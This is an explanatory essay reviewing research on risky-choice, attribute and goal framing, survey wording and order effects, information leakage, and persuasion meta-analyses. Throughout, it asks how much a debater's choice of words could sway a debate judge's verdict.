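Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also support the effect. Kühberger published one on risky choices in 1998 and another with Steiger in 2018. Both analyses compared versions of the task that differed in the amount of risk, how people responded, and subject matter, such as gambling or health. Kühberger reports that most of these differences changed the size of the effect, but not dramatically, and none eliminated it.

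In the original problem, the certain option mentions only the people saved or only the people who die, and leaves the reader to work out the rest. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* examined 81 versions of the task with samples of 906 and 521 people. It found that the usual framing effect can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options include only positive information, only negative information, or both. Adding a few words can therefore remove one of the most reliable framing effects in psychology. Critics take such results as a sign that the two original wordings do not convey the same information.

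Evidence on the other two types has moved in different directions. Piñon and Gambara (2005), in *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, pooled 51 studies from 1997 to 2003 with nearly 13,500 people. The average effect sizes were 0.44 for both risky-choice and goal framing and 0.26 for attribute framing. Although attribute framing had the smallest effect, Kühberger considers it robust and reliable. It shrinks or disappears when people can try the product themselves, but debate judges usually have no comparable way to check a claim.

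Goal framing has held up much worse. Kühberger cites several later meta-analyses that found very small effects, most of them not statistically significant. In a 2020 experiment by Dorison and colleagues, 15,929 people in 84 countries read the same four recommendations about COVID-19, such as wearing a mask in public. Some read that following these steps could "protect yourself and others", and the rest read that failing to follow them could "endanger yourself and others".

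The warning raised people's intention to follow the advice by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.03). It had equally small effects on their views about government policy and on whether they asked for more information. The average intention was already 6.47 out of 7, which left little room for an increase, but the answers on policy and information were more spread out. The warning did make people more anxious (*d* = 0.25). A frightening speech in a debate might worry the judge without changing the verdict.

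### What publication bias does to the estimates

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find a large effect than studies that find a small effect or none, so the average published effect tends to be too high. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, measured this problem in 146 experiments with 49,564 people. Each experiment described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. In the experiments that showed each wording to a different group, the average *d* was 0.50.

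Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and unusually many results were just barely statistically significant. To correct for this, McDonald and colleagues used trim and fill, a method that adds imaginary studies with weak results until the small studies are spread evenly around the average. They had to add 93, which lowered the average effect to 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28).

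That correction is probably too severe for the disease problem. Published experiments that used the problem's original wording had an average *d* of 0.55. Many Labs found 0.60, and publication bias can't have inflated that figure because Klein and colleagues reported all 36 samples.

The evidence for framing effects is weaker outside the disease problem. Of the 243 estimates that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or modified versions of it. A rough calculation from their averages gives a mean of about 0.3 for the other 36, before any correction for publication bias.

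The next table converts the main estimates into differences in answers between the two wordings, assuming people chose between two answers and were evenly divided overall.

| Estimate | *d* | Equivalent difference |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, 1981 | 1.13 | 50 points |
| Disease problem, Klein and colleagues | 0.60 | 29 points |
| Moral choices, published average, McDonald and colleagues | 0.50 | 24 points |
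| Moral choices, corrected average, McDonald and colleagues | 0.22 | 11 points |
| Attributes, Piñon and Gambara | 0.26 | 13 points |
| Goals (intentions), Dorison and colleagues | 0.03 | 1.5 points |

These figures compare a positive wording with a negative one, whereas the 8.6 points in the detective experiment by Liu and colleagues compare a manipulated speech with a neutral baseline. It is therefore fairer to compare the 8.6 points with about half of each figure. Attribute framing would then move verdicts by six or seven points, with a much smaller edit than rewriting a whole speech. But the attribute estimate is not corrected for publication bias, and none of these experiments had an opponent who could point out the other wording.

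### Framing of moral verdicts

These differences are average shifts, so they don't show how many individual verdicts the wording changed. Philosophers have debated this question because it affects whether people can trust their moral intuitions. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that if the wording or order of moral problems alters people's verdicts, those verdicts are unreliable and need support from further argument. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that one has to know how likely a particular verdict was to change under a different framing, and that showing some framing effect isn't enough.

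She estimated this by subtracting one group's result from the other's. In one experiment, a man lies to a buyer about a car that is likely to break down. People judged three versions of the lie, in which the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger, but when the friend came first, only 66% did. Demaree-Cotton concluded that 22% of the verdicts depended on the order. Across 30 statistically significant effects, an average of about 20% of verdicts changed. She left out 12 comparisons with no significant effect, and including them would lower the average to about 16%.

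McDonald and colleagues objected that the difference between two groups' verdicts is not the flip rate, the chance that a random person's verdict depends on the frame. The difference measures only net movement, so it equals the flip rate only if nobody moves against the trend. In the car experiment, the flip rate is at least 22%. It could be as high as 46% if all of the 34% who saw no difference when the friend came first would have seen one in the other order, while 12% moved the opposite way. Even then, 54% of people would have given the same verdict in both orders. By contrast, the flip rate for the disease problem in its original form could be anything from 50% to 94%.

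Statistical significance does not narrow this range, because it depends on sample size as well as effect size. With a sample as large as that of Many Labs, a shift of only 2.5 percentage points would be significant, and it could occur even if 97.5% of people gave the same verdict under both wordings.

The 80% figure is also a poor guide to the effects of rewording. Of Demaree-Cotton's 30 effects, 26 came from changing which cases people read first. The other four came from changing the person facing a dilemma from "Jim" or "John" to "you", which she thought might be a morally relevant difference. She excluded the disease problem because participants say which programme they favour, not which one is right. McDonald and colleagues included it, and it supplied most of their evidence, which partly explains why the two reviews disagree.

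Demaree-Cotton suspected that framing matters less for everyday moral questions, where people have firm opinions, than for the strange dilemmas in these studies. Framing is likely to affect debate judges more than it affects people answering everyday moral questions, since judges often have to decide on subjects they know little about.

It is also unclear how much reliability is enough. Sinnott-Armstrong considered a 45% chance of error too high for a justified belief, and Demaree-Cotton thought 80% reliability was enough for a belief that people remain willing to revise. Many debates would need more than that, as the physics debates of Barnes and Christiano did.

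Showing the same people both wordings gives a more direct measure of how many would change their minds. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) did this with 102 people for all three types of framing, showing the two versions a week apart. Only 19 of the 109 articles in the review by McDonald and colleagues used such a design. These experiments also found an effect, with an average *d* of 0.67. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.50 from separate groups, because the effect is divided by the variation in people's changes instead of the variation in their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of moral framing this way and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

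Counting changed verdicts can miss part of the framing effect. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argued that even if people's moral verdicts are fairly stable, framing affects how strongly they hold them. Similarly, when debate judges state a probability, a debater's choice of words may raise or lower their confidence without changing which side they favour.

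## How question wording and answer order shift survey responses

The disease problem describes an imaginary emergency, so people may have no settled view to report. Survey researchers have found similar shifts on subjects about which many people do have opinions, such as free speech, abortion and public spending. A common explanation is that people usually form an answer when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than recalling one they already had.

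### Forbidding and not allowing

Most of the evidence comes from split-ballot experiments. As NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) explains, researchers randomly split a sample in half and show each half a different version of a question. The two halves differ in opinion only by chance, so any gap between their answers that is too large to be chance comes from the change in the question. Because each person sees only one version, the method measures the average shift in answers but not how many people would change theirs.

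Donald Rugg published a famous example of a wording effect in 1941. He asked some people whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reports that the share who said "no" to forbidding the speeches was 21 percentage points higher than the share who said "yes" to allowing them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the same asymmetry decades later. Krosnick and Schuman repeated the question in two national telephone surveys. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) reports a gap of 18.6 points in December 1983 and 10.7 points four months later.

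Holleman pooled the experiments on "forbid" and "allow" in a meta-analysis. Kamoen and colleagues report that the effect was large on average but varied so much between experiments that some new ones should be expected to show the opposite result.

One explanation is that indifferent people say "no" to both questions, as Hippler and Schwarz propose in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*. Suppose 60 people in 100 want to allow the speeches, 20 want to forbid them, and 20 don't care. Then 60 say "yes" to allowing them and 80 say "no" to forbidding them, a 20-point gap even though nobody's opinion depends on the wording. Holleman's experiments in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* also suggest that the asymmetry arises when people translate similar attitudes into the available answers.

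Indifference probably does not fully explain the effect. In the 1983 survey, the gap was 17.0 points among people who said they were very certain about the issue and 18.9 points among those who found it difficult.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The General Social Survey, which NORC has run in the United States since the 1970s, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each of a series of public problems. Since 1984, randomly chosen groups of respondents have heard different names for eleven of these problems. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) combined 15 of these surveys, covering about 29,300 people. The table shows how much responses differed between the two wordings for seven of the problems.

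| Standard wording | Alternative wording | Gap in share saying "too little" |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | 43.7 points |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | 26.3 points |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | 10.2 points |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | 7.0 points |
| Improving and protecting the environment | The environment | 1.3 points |
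| The military, armaments and defense | National defense | 0.7 points |
| The space exploration program | Space exploration | 0.1 points |

The amount of text changed is a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Removing "improving and protecting" cuts most of the words in the environment item but barely changes the answers. The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from chance, even in a sample this large.

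The welfare gap is also stable. It was at least 38 points in all 15 surveys, always with more support for spending on the poor than on welfare. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) examined the data from 1986 to 2010 and found that the effect remained significant across subgroups as small as a fifth of the sample.

However, a similar wording change had no significant effect in a June 2024 YouGov poll of 1,105 Americans. Half of them answered questions about "government welfare", such as whether most recipients have jobs, and half about "government assistance". The poll could have missed a gap of a few points, but not one of forty. Both of YouGov's phrases refer to government programmes, whereas "assistance to the poor" also mentions the people who need help. Some of the gap in the General Social Survey may therefore come from the words "the poor", and the two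 items may not be about quite the same thing.

It would be useful to compare these gaps with the effect of a change that should make no difference, such as a typing error. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, misspelled words and scrambled letters in survey questions for nine language models, all now outdated. Every model changed its answers significantly in response to at least some of these errors. Tjuatja and colleagues did not test any human respondents and relied on earlier research for the comparison with people. The work they cite on scrambled letters is about recognising words, and people who can read a misspelled argument might still trust it less.

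The best human comparisons are edits like the one to the space item, or like adding "or oppose" to a question that begins "Would you favor". Krosnick and Schuman treat the versions with and without "or oppose" as the same question because earlier studies found nearly identical answers. Some rewordings don't seem to change the average opinion.

### The order of answers and questions

Changing the order of the answers can also shift responses. In late 1982, interviewers asked Americans by telephone whether the country's oil would run out in about 15 years or there would still be plenty in 25 years. The share who expected it to run out was 12.9 percentage points higher when the interviewer read that answer last. The effect was 9.5 points when Krosnick and Schuman repeated the experiment the next year. A judge might likewise favour whichever debater spoke last.

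People who read a list of answers themselves, unlike people who hear it read aloud, tend to favour the ones at the top. Any correction for this effect would therefore depend on whether judges read a debate or listen to it.

Earlier questions can affect answers to later ones. In 1979, 68% of people said that a married woman who wanted no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Only 49% said so when the interviewer had just asked about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. In three repetitions, the gap ranged from 9 to 24 points. Perhaps not wanting more children seems a weaker reason right after a medical one.

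In another experiment, the share of people who said Japan should be allowed to restrict American imports was 27 percentage points higher if they had just been asked whether the United States should be allowed to restrict Japanese imports. The first question may remind people that a rule should apply to both countries, a relevant point they might otherwise have missed.

### Settling for the first acceptable answer

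Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divide answering a survey question into four stages. People interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and memories, combine these into a judgment, and fit the judgment to one of the available answers. A change in wording could affect any stage.

People may also answer survey questions carelessly. The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) used this idea to explain the effects of answer order. Someone reading a list considers the first answer, thinks of a reason to accept it, and may stop there. On the telephone, the interviewer reads the second answer before the person has much time to consider the first. The person then starts with the last answer, which is still fresh in memory, and may stop there.

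If this is right, order should matter most when a question is hard to think about or people have little reason to try. But careless reading does not always make people more sensitive to wording. In YouGov's experiment on question formats, people rated their support for a list of bans, and many apparently missed the word "ban" in the instructions above the list, even when it was bold and underlined. Their answers made sense only when the word appeared in every item. Similarly, a judge who skims an argument may not react to a clever phrase or to a change from "most engineers" to "some engineers".

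### Sampling whatever comes to mind

Satisficing does not explain the welfare gap very well, since both versions of the question offer the same answers in the same order. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that people hold many *considerations* about an issue, some of which conflict. A question brings a few of them to mind, and the answer is roughly the average of those few.

Take a woman who has as many reasons to favour public aid as to oppose it. She knows families who can't afford food, and she has read about people who cheat the system. Three considerations come to mind when she hears a question, and she sides with the majority of them. The wording affects which ones she thinks of:

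- **"Assistance to the poor"** makes her think of needy families, so each consideration has a 60% chance of being favourable. The chance that at least two of the three are favourable is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%.
- **"Welfare"** makes her think of cheating and waste, so the chance for each consideration is only 30%. The same calculation gives 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or about 22%.

The wording lowers her chance of supporting more spending by 43 points, although her beliefs are the same in both cases. I chose the percentages to match the real gap, so they illustrate the model but are not evidence for it.

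Some direct evidence suggests that "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" bring different things to mind. In Smith's *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), people who thought their taxes were too high tended to oppose more spending on welfare, but they were slightly more likely than others to want more assistance to the poor. Thoughts of cost and waste seem to influence answers mainly when the question uses the word "welfare". Smith also checked whether "welfare" was a code word for race. Racial attitudes predicted the answers to both versions equally well, so they do not explain the gap.

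A recent test gave the model less support. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, measured occasion noise by asking people the same question twice in one survey. If the preceding question determines which considerations come to mind, putting the same question before it each time should make the two answers agree more often. Doing so made almost no difference to agreement, although the preceding questions did shift people's answers on average.

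That result is evidence against the idea that the preceding question determines the answer, but it doesn't rule out a weaker influence. If the preceding question raises someone's chance of saying "yes" from 60% to 70%, the chance that they give two different answers falls only from 48% to 42%. Jenke and King also compared four questions from a national election survey with improved versions, and none of the improvements significantly changed how often people switched answers.

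### Whether strong opinions resist

Survey researchers long assumed that wording mainly affects people with weak opinions. Krosnick and Schuman tested this in 27 experiments between 1974 and 1984 by also asking people how strongly they felt, how important the issue was to them, or how certain they were. The table gives the average shift in six of the experiments that asked about certainty.

| Change to the survey | More certain people | Less certain people |
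|---|---|---|
| Order of answers, oil (1982) | 8.9 points | 18.3 points |
| Order of questions, abortion (1979) | 10.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Order of questions, abortion (1983) | 25.0 points | 22.0 points |
| Order of questions, imports (1983) | 30.7 points | 22.7 points |
| "Forbid" or "allow" (1983) | 17.0 points | 18.9 points |
| Added counterargument, trade unions (1983) | 7.0 points | 0.3 points |

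Strong feelings reliably protected people from shifts in their answers only when the survey offered a middle answer, such as keeping the penalties for marijuana "about the same as they are now". People with weaker feelings were much more likely to choose that answer. In the other experiments, strong feelings went with smaller shifts, as expected, in 13 comparisons and with larger shifts in 18. These counts include three comparisons that questioned the same people twice.

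The oil experiment is hard to interpret because few of the more certain people expected the oil to run out, which left less room for their answers to move. The odds of giving that answer (the share who gave it divided by the share who did not) rose by a factor of 2.4 among the more certain and 2.2 among the less certain, so Krosnick and Schuman considered the two groups equally susceptible. But the change in percentage points is more relevant for counting changed verdicts, and it was smaller among the more certain.

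Certainty, importance and intensity may also be the wrong things to measure. Krosnick and Schuman mention an experiment by Chaiken and Baldwin in which the wording of earlier questions had more effect on people whose feelings about a subject did not match their beliefs about it. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, measured attitude strength in several ways three weeks before their experiment and found that it did influence the effects of earlier questions. A debate judge's stated confidence is still weak evidence that a different wording would have produced the same verdict.

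### From a short question to a long argument

Survey research applies most directly to the question the judge answers at the end of a debate, which is usually as short as a survey question. An undecided judge might not give opposite answers to "Should the town install the filter?" and "Should the town reject the filter?" Researchers can keep the question the same in every debate, but its wording could then tilt all the verdicts in one direction.

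In 12 experiments on a similar task, Kamoen and colleagues had Dutch readers rate a text they had just read, such as a leaflet about giving up smoking. Readers rated a text as more personal when the survey asked how *impersonal* it was than when it asked how personal it was, by an average of 0.59 points on a scale of about seven. But the choice of adjective had a reliable effect for only five of the 13 pairs tested. The pairs without a reliable effect included "clear" and "unclear", as well as "logically arranged" and "illogically arranged", which are closer to what a debate judge has to assess.

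Most survey questions ask about preferences, but the oil experiment suggests that order can also affect factual judgments. Its participants had only a few seconds and no evidence to consult, so a judge who has read a whole debate may be less easily swayed.

A debate also supplies considerations that a survey respondent would have to remember. Some versions of a question about gun permits added a sentence saying that the law might interfere too much with the right to own guns, which lowered support by 1 to 8 points in five surveys. In a debate, the opponent would normally raise such an objection however the first speaker worded the proposal.

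Under the sampling model, a longer argument may protect a judge from one loaded word but leave the judge more exposed to a slant that runs all the way through. If an evenly divided judge decides on three considerations, and a loaded word makes one of them unfavourable, the chance of a favourable verdict falls from 50% to 25%. With nine considerations, it falls only to 36%, because the other eight dilute the effect of the word. But if the wording influences every consideration, as in the welfare example, going from three to nine widens the gap from 43 points to 63.

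## The view that a reworded question conveys different information

"Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" may mean different things. Some critics of framing research argue that even two wordings with the same literal content can give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. If so, some people whose answers change with the wording are reasoning well.

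### What a choice of words reveals

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this *information leakage*. In *Framing Effects and Rationality* (2008), they accept that "the cup is half full" and "the cup is half empty" are logically equivalent, since each is true whenever the other is. But an experimenter has to put the fact into words, so the participant also learns which wording the speaker chose, and may draw different conclusions from each. Sher and McKenzie call two wordings *information equivalent* only if the listener can draw no relevant conclusion from the speaker's choice between them.

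McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested this in 2003 by asking people to describe a 4-ounce cup filled to the 2-ounce line. The blog post *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018) reports that 88% chose "half full" if the cup had previously been empty, compared with 31% if it had been full.

A listener can use these figures and Bayes' rule to infer how the cup started. If it was equally likely to have started empty or full, a listener who hears "half full" should put the chance that it started empty at 0.88/(0.88 + 0.31), or 74%. A listener who hears "half empty" should put the chance that it started full at 0.69/(0.69 + 0.12), or 85%. "Half empty" is the stronger clue because people use it only 12% of the time when the cup started empty, while they use "half full" 31% of the time when the cup started full.

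Listeners do draw these conclusions. In a task described in *Focus, polarity and framing effects* (Ingram, 2010), Mary returns to her kitchen, finds that the contents of her glass have changed, and calls it half full. Readers tended to infer that the glass had been empty. According to *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025), when she called it half empty, they inferred even more readily that it had been full, as the calculation predicts. In another experiment, people poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both were half filled. When the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup", they were more likely to hand over the one that had been full. Most people would not think of this as interpreting evidence, and questionnaires showed that the participants had not guessed the purpose of the task.

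The strength of the clue depends on how people in a community usually talk. Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, repeated the glass task with 200 people in Japan. When the glass had been empty, 40% chose "half full", compared with 21% when it had been full. By the same calculation, "half full" was now the better clue, at 66% compared with 57% for "half empty".

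Speakers may also reveal more than they intend. Of the people in Japan whose choice fitted the pattern, 47% mentioned the earlier water level when explaining their choice. In a second experiment, Honda and colleagues merely showed people a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass beforehand. This still affected their descriptions, but nobody gave the picture as a reason.

A description can also reveal the speaker's opinion. Sher and McKenzie had people read about either a brilliant or a hopeless research team, then describe the team's record to a manager. Both teams had the same record of successes and failures, but people who read about the brilliant team were much more likely to report the number of successes. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think well of the team.

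The reversed description of the filter trial works the same way. An engineer who reports that the water "did not stay clean in 10 of 100 homes" may be hinting that other filters fail less often. A judge who doesn't know how filters usually perform has a reason to think less of this one.

### Whether the inference produces the effect

People might draw such inferences and still respond to the wording for some other reason, such as the pleasant associations of a positive word. Leong and colleagues tried to separate the two in 2017 with a basketball player who "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". McKenzie and colleagues describe how they divided the work among three groups:

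1. The first group rated the player's value to a team, and rated him higher after reading "made".
2. The second group estimated how often a typical player scores. Their estimates were lower after reading "made", which made this player look better by comparison.
3. The third group read that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, so the wording was the same for everyone. Each person also saw one estimate from the second group, presented as background information.

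People in the third group valued the player more if the estimate they received came from someone who had read "made". The inference alone was therefore enough to produce a framing effect, although this doesn't prove that it explains the whole effect in the first group.

A second experiment also supports the explanation. On questions about basketball, people who knew a lot about the sport, and so had less need to guess what was typical, showed a much smaller effect. The same people were as susceptible as others when the question was about a medical treatment, so their knowledge of basketball, rather than a general resistance to wording, seems to have reduced the effect.

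### "At least 200 people will be saved"

Information leakage explains the disease problem less well. The wording applies to both the certain option and the gamble, so it isn't obvious why mentioning lives saved should favour the certain one. Sher and McKenzie asked people which programme they preferred, then asked them to describe each option in terms they chose themselves. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But both groups tended to describe the gamble in the same mixed terms: a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 people and a two-in-three chance that all of them would die. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established what a speaker reveals by describing both options in terms of lives saved, as the original problem does.

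David Mandel proposed a different explanation in 2014. He suggested that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "*at least* 200 people will be saved", so the certain option saves 200 or more. Under the second wording, at least 400 people die, so the certain option saves 200 or fewer. The gamble saves 200 on average under either wording. Someone who takes the certain option under the first wording and the gamble under the second is then consistent.

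The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation suggests why readers might differ. He held that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give as much information as the conversation requires. "Some of the engineers judged it reliable" therefore suggests that most did not, though the sentence would be true if all of them did. On one common account, "200 people will be saved" would also be true if 300 were saved, and listeners hear "exactly 200" because a speaker who expected more survivors would have said so. The disease problem may weaken that expectation. Its description of the gamble covers all 600 people, but its description of the certain option doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader might suppose that their fate is unknown.

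Mandel gave participants a similar problem about 600 people in a war zone and then asked how they had understood the numbers. Sixty-four percent took them to mean "at least" that many. This group showed a framing effect, while those who read the numbers as exact did not. However, participants reported their interpretation after choosing, so some may have settled on the reading that justified their choice.

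Adding the word "exactly" tests this view more directly. The table compares the share of people who chose the certain option in three sets of results from *Exactly* (Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, 2013).

| Experiment | Lives saved | Deaths | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 points |
| Uri Simonsohn's classes, with "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 points |

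The gap in Mandel's experiment halved, but with only about 38 people in each group, the reduction could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.29). Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Simonsohn's figures come from 250 students over two years. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the "at least" reading also fits gambles for money poorly, because few people would take a sure gain of $240 to mean $240 or more. This reading may contribute to the effect in the disease problem but is unlikely to be the main cause.

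### Completing and cutting the options

In 1995 Anton Kühberger removed the ambiguity by rewording the certain option to state what would happen to the other 400 people as well as the 200. The framing effect then disappeared.

That result is consistent with prospect theory as well as with the view that readers respond to missing information. Kühberger's edit removed the ambiguity, but the completed sentence also mentions both a gain and a loss, so it no longer gives the reader a single reference point.

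Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd instead removed parts of the gamble. In its usual form, the gamble has one outcome in which "nobody" is saved or "nobody" dies, and another that affects all 600 people. They found that the framing effect disappears when the "nobody" outcome is deleted from both wordings and grows when only that outcome is kept. Either way, readers can work out the deleted part because the two probabilities must add up to one. Kühberger likewise reports that such deletions radically change the effect.

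Reyna and Brainerd explain this with *fuzzy-trace theory*, which holds that people reduce the numbers to a rough gist. The lives-saved version becomes a choice between saving some people and saving either some or nobody, so the certain option seems better. Without the "nobody" outcome, both options are reduced to saving some people, and the gist no longer favours either. On this explanation, deleting the words has an effect because it changes the emphasis, not because it leaves readers without a fact.

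The most recent evidence suggests that missing information doesn't fully explain the framing effect. In 2024, the study of 81 versions of the task concluded that mismatched descriptions were partly responsible for the effect. A 2026 replication and extension, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found that some of the effect remains when readers have all the information about both options.

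### Whether people regard the effect as a mistake

Kahneman and Tversky believed that most people, on reflection, would want to answer both versions of a problem the same way. They supported this with anecdotes but no figures. When Deborah Frisch asked people who had shown the effect in the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said they should treat the two versions alike.

McKenzie and colleagues report similar disagreement about attribute framing. When people rated the same ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", 45% gave two different ratings. Only 15% of participants changed a rating when they saw the descriptions side by side, and 2% did so after reading arguments for and against consistency. In another experiment, just over half thought it would be wise for a patient to be influenced by whether a doctor mentioned the cure rate or the failure rate.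 McKenzie and colleagues caution that the results may depend on how they phrased the arguments, and they cite work by Nielsen and Rehbeck, who used another method and got rather different results.

These answers count against Kahneman and Tversky's claim about what people want, but people can approve of an inference that misleads them. McKenzie and colleagues also argue that many choices have no single best option, so a frame may change which option someone chooses without causing an error. That defence is little help to a judge deciding whether a factual claim is true.

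### A reasonable inference can still mislead

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math". The sentence states that the groups are equal, but it hints that boys are better by using them as the standard of comparison. In the first experiment, 597 people read a short report on a study that had found no difference between the groups. The report used either girls or boys as the standard. Participants then had to say which group was naturally more skilled.

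Most participants later cited the comparison as an influence on their answer. Of these, 51% chose boys when boys were the standard, compared with 29% when girls were. Among those who didn't cite it, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. The effect also appeared with children from Montana and Wyoming, about whom people had no clear stereotype.

People who were better at inferring a writer's beliefs from such sentences were more likely to choose the group used as the standard. This suggests that careful readers are not immune to wording. Skill at picking up hints can lead a reader to a wrong conclusion when the hint is false. Holmes and colleagues had assigned the sentences at random, so the order of the groups was not evidence of mathematical ability. Participants also couldn't answer that the groups were equal, which may have made them rely more on the hint.

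The people who noticed the comparison seem to have discounted it when it matched a stereotype, but not when it was about Montana and Wyoming. Holmes and colleagues suggest testing whether readers also discount hints from a writer they consider ill-informed or politically opposed to them. A debate judge faces a similar problem, because each debater has an interest in the verdict.

### When the speaker is trying to win

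Suppose neutral engineers say a filter "kept the water clean in 90 of 100 homes" 80% of the time if it is better than most filters, and 40% of the time if it is worse. The rest of the time, they say it failed in 10 of 100 homes. A judge who starts out undecided and hears the positive description should put the chance that the filter is better than most at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. But an advocate for the filter would use the positive description in either case, so the advocate's choice of wording gives the judge no information and the estimate should stay at 50%. A judge who treated the advocate like a neutral engineer would overestimate the chance by 17 percentage points.

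An opponent who uses the negative description may not restore the balance. Neutral engineers would choose it 20% of the time for a better filter and 60% of the time for a worse one. If the judge treats both descriptions as independent hints from neutral speakers, the odds become 2 × ⅓, or 2 to 3, and the probability that the filter is better falls to 40%. The negative wording outweighs the positive one because it is rarer in ordinary speech, so it seems more informative.

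People have some sense that sellers choose their words. In experiments by Gideon Keren that Ingram describes, participants preferred to buy from a butcher who advertised meat as "75% lean", but said they would trust one who advertised it as "25% fat" more. The mismatch was smaller when they had to say whom they trusted before choosing where to buy. Distrust of a speaker may therefore have little effect on a judge who isn't thinking about it when deciding.

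An advocate's wording can still be informative, however. A debater who writes "some of the engineers judged it reliable" would presumably have written "most" if that were true, since "most" would help more. As long as the opponent can expose a false claim, the judge can reasonably treat "some" as an admission that "most" would be false. The judge should ignore wording that any advocate would choose, but pay attention when an advocate passes up a stronger claim.

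The basketball experiments suggest a simpler way to keep judges from being swayed by how a number is described. A judge who knows that comparable filters keep water clean in 85 of 100 homes doesn't need to guess from a debater's phrasing whether 90 is a good result.

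## The view that most wording changes move people little

After decades of experiments, many persuasion researchers think that the choice between two versions of a message usually matters little. In these experiments, they show each version to a different group and compare how far each persuades people. They are more interested in ordinary rewordings, while framing psychologists and their critics study rewordings that reliably change people's answers and disagree about why they do.

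### Thirty ways to vary a message

*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) brings together 30 meta-analyses, each about a different way of varying a message. One compares metaphors with literal language, and another compares messages that mention opposing arguments with messages that leave them out. Together they include 1,149 studies and 280,591 people.

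For each variation, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated the average correlation *r* between the version people received and how much it persuaded them. The median of the 30 averages was 0.10. If people choose between two answers and are evenly divided overall, a correlation of 0.10 is a gap of 10 percentage points, such as 55% support after one version and 45% after the other. The table lists seven of the variations, each with the range in which the next result would probably fall.

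| Version expected to persuade more | Comparisons | Average *r* | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains instead of losses | 165 | 0.016 | −0.149 to 0.180 |
| Intense instead of mild language | 15 | 0.018 | −0.195 to 0.230 |
| Rhetorical questions instead of statements | 18 | 0.059 | −0.103 to 0.218 |
| Metaphors instead of literal language | 91 | 0.070 | −0.119 to 0.254 |
| Explicit instead of implicit arguments | 18 | 0.138 | −0.113 to 0.372 |
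| Strong instead of weak arguments | 13 | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| More instead of less evidence | 31 | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

Persuasion researchers call an *r* of 0.10 small, but the equivalent 10 points would matter to a debater and is more than the 8.6 in the detective experiment by Liu and colleagues. An edit that changes only the wording probably has a smaller effect. The first four rows mostly concern how a writer makes a point, and their averages are equivalent to between 2 and 7 points. The last three rows cover changes to what the message says.

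Publication bias may also have inflated the averages, as O'Keefe and Hoeken acknowledge. The median study had 161 participants, and at that size a difference is statistically significant only if *r* is at least about 0.15, which is larger than most of the averages. If journals preferred significant results, they would therefore have tended to publish overestimates.

### The average message and the next one

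Someone choosing between two wordings can't tell from the average effect which will work better this time. The *confidence interval* gives the plausible range for that average, while the *prediction interval* gives the plausible range for the effect in the next comparable study.

For metaphors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.047 to 0.094, so metaphors almost certainly help on average. The prediction interval, which covers the likely effect of a new metaphor, is about eight times as wide, from a loss of 12 points (−0.12) to a gain of 25 (0.25). If the true effects follow a bell curve, the literal version would do better about 23% of the time.

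Four times as many comparisons would shrink the confidence interval to roughly 0.058 to 0.082. The prediction interval would hardly change, because the effect of using a metaphor really differs from case to case.

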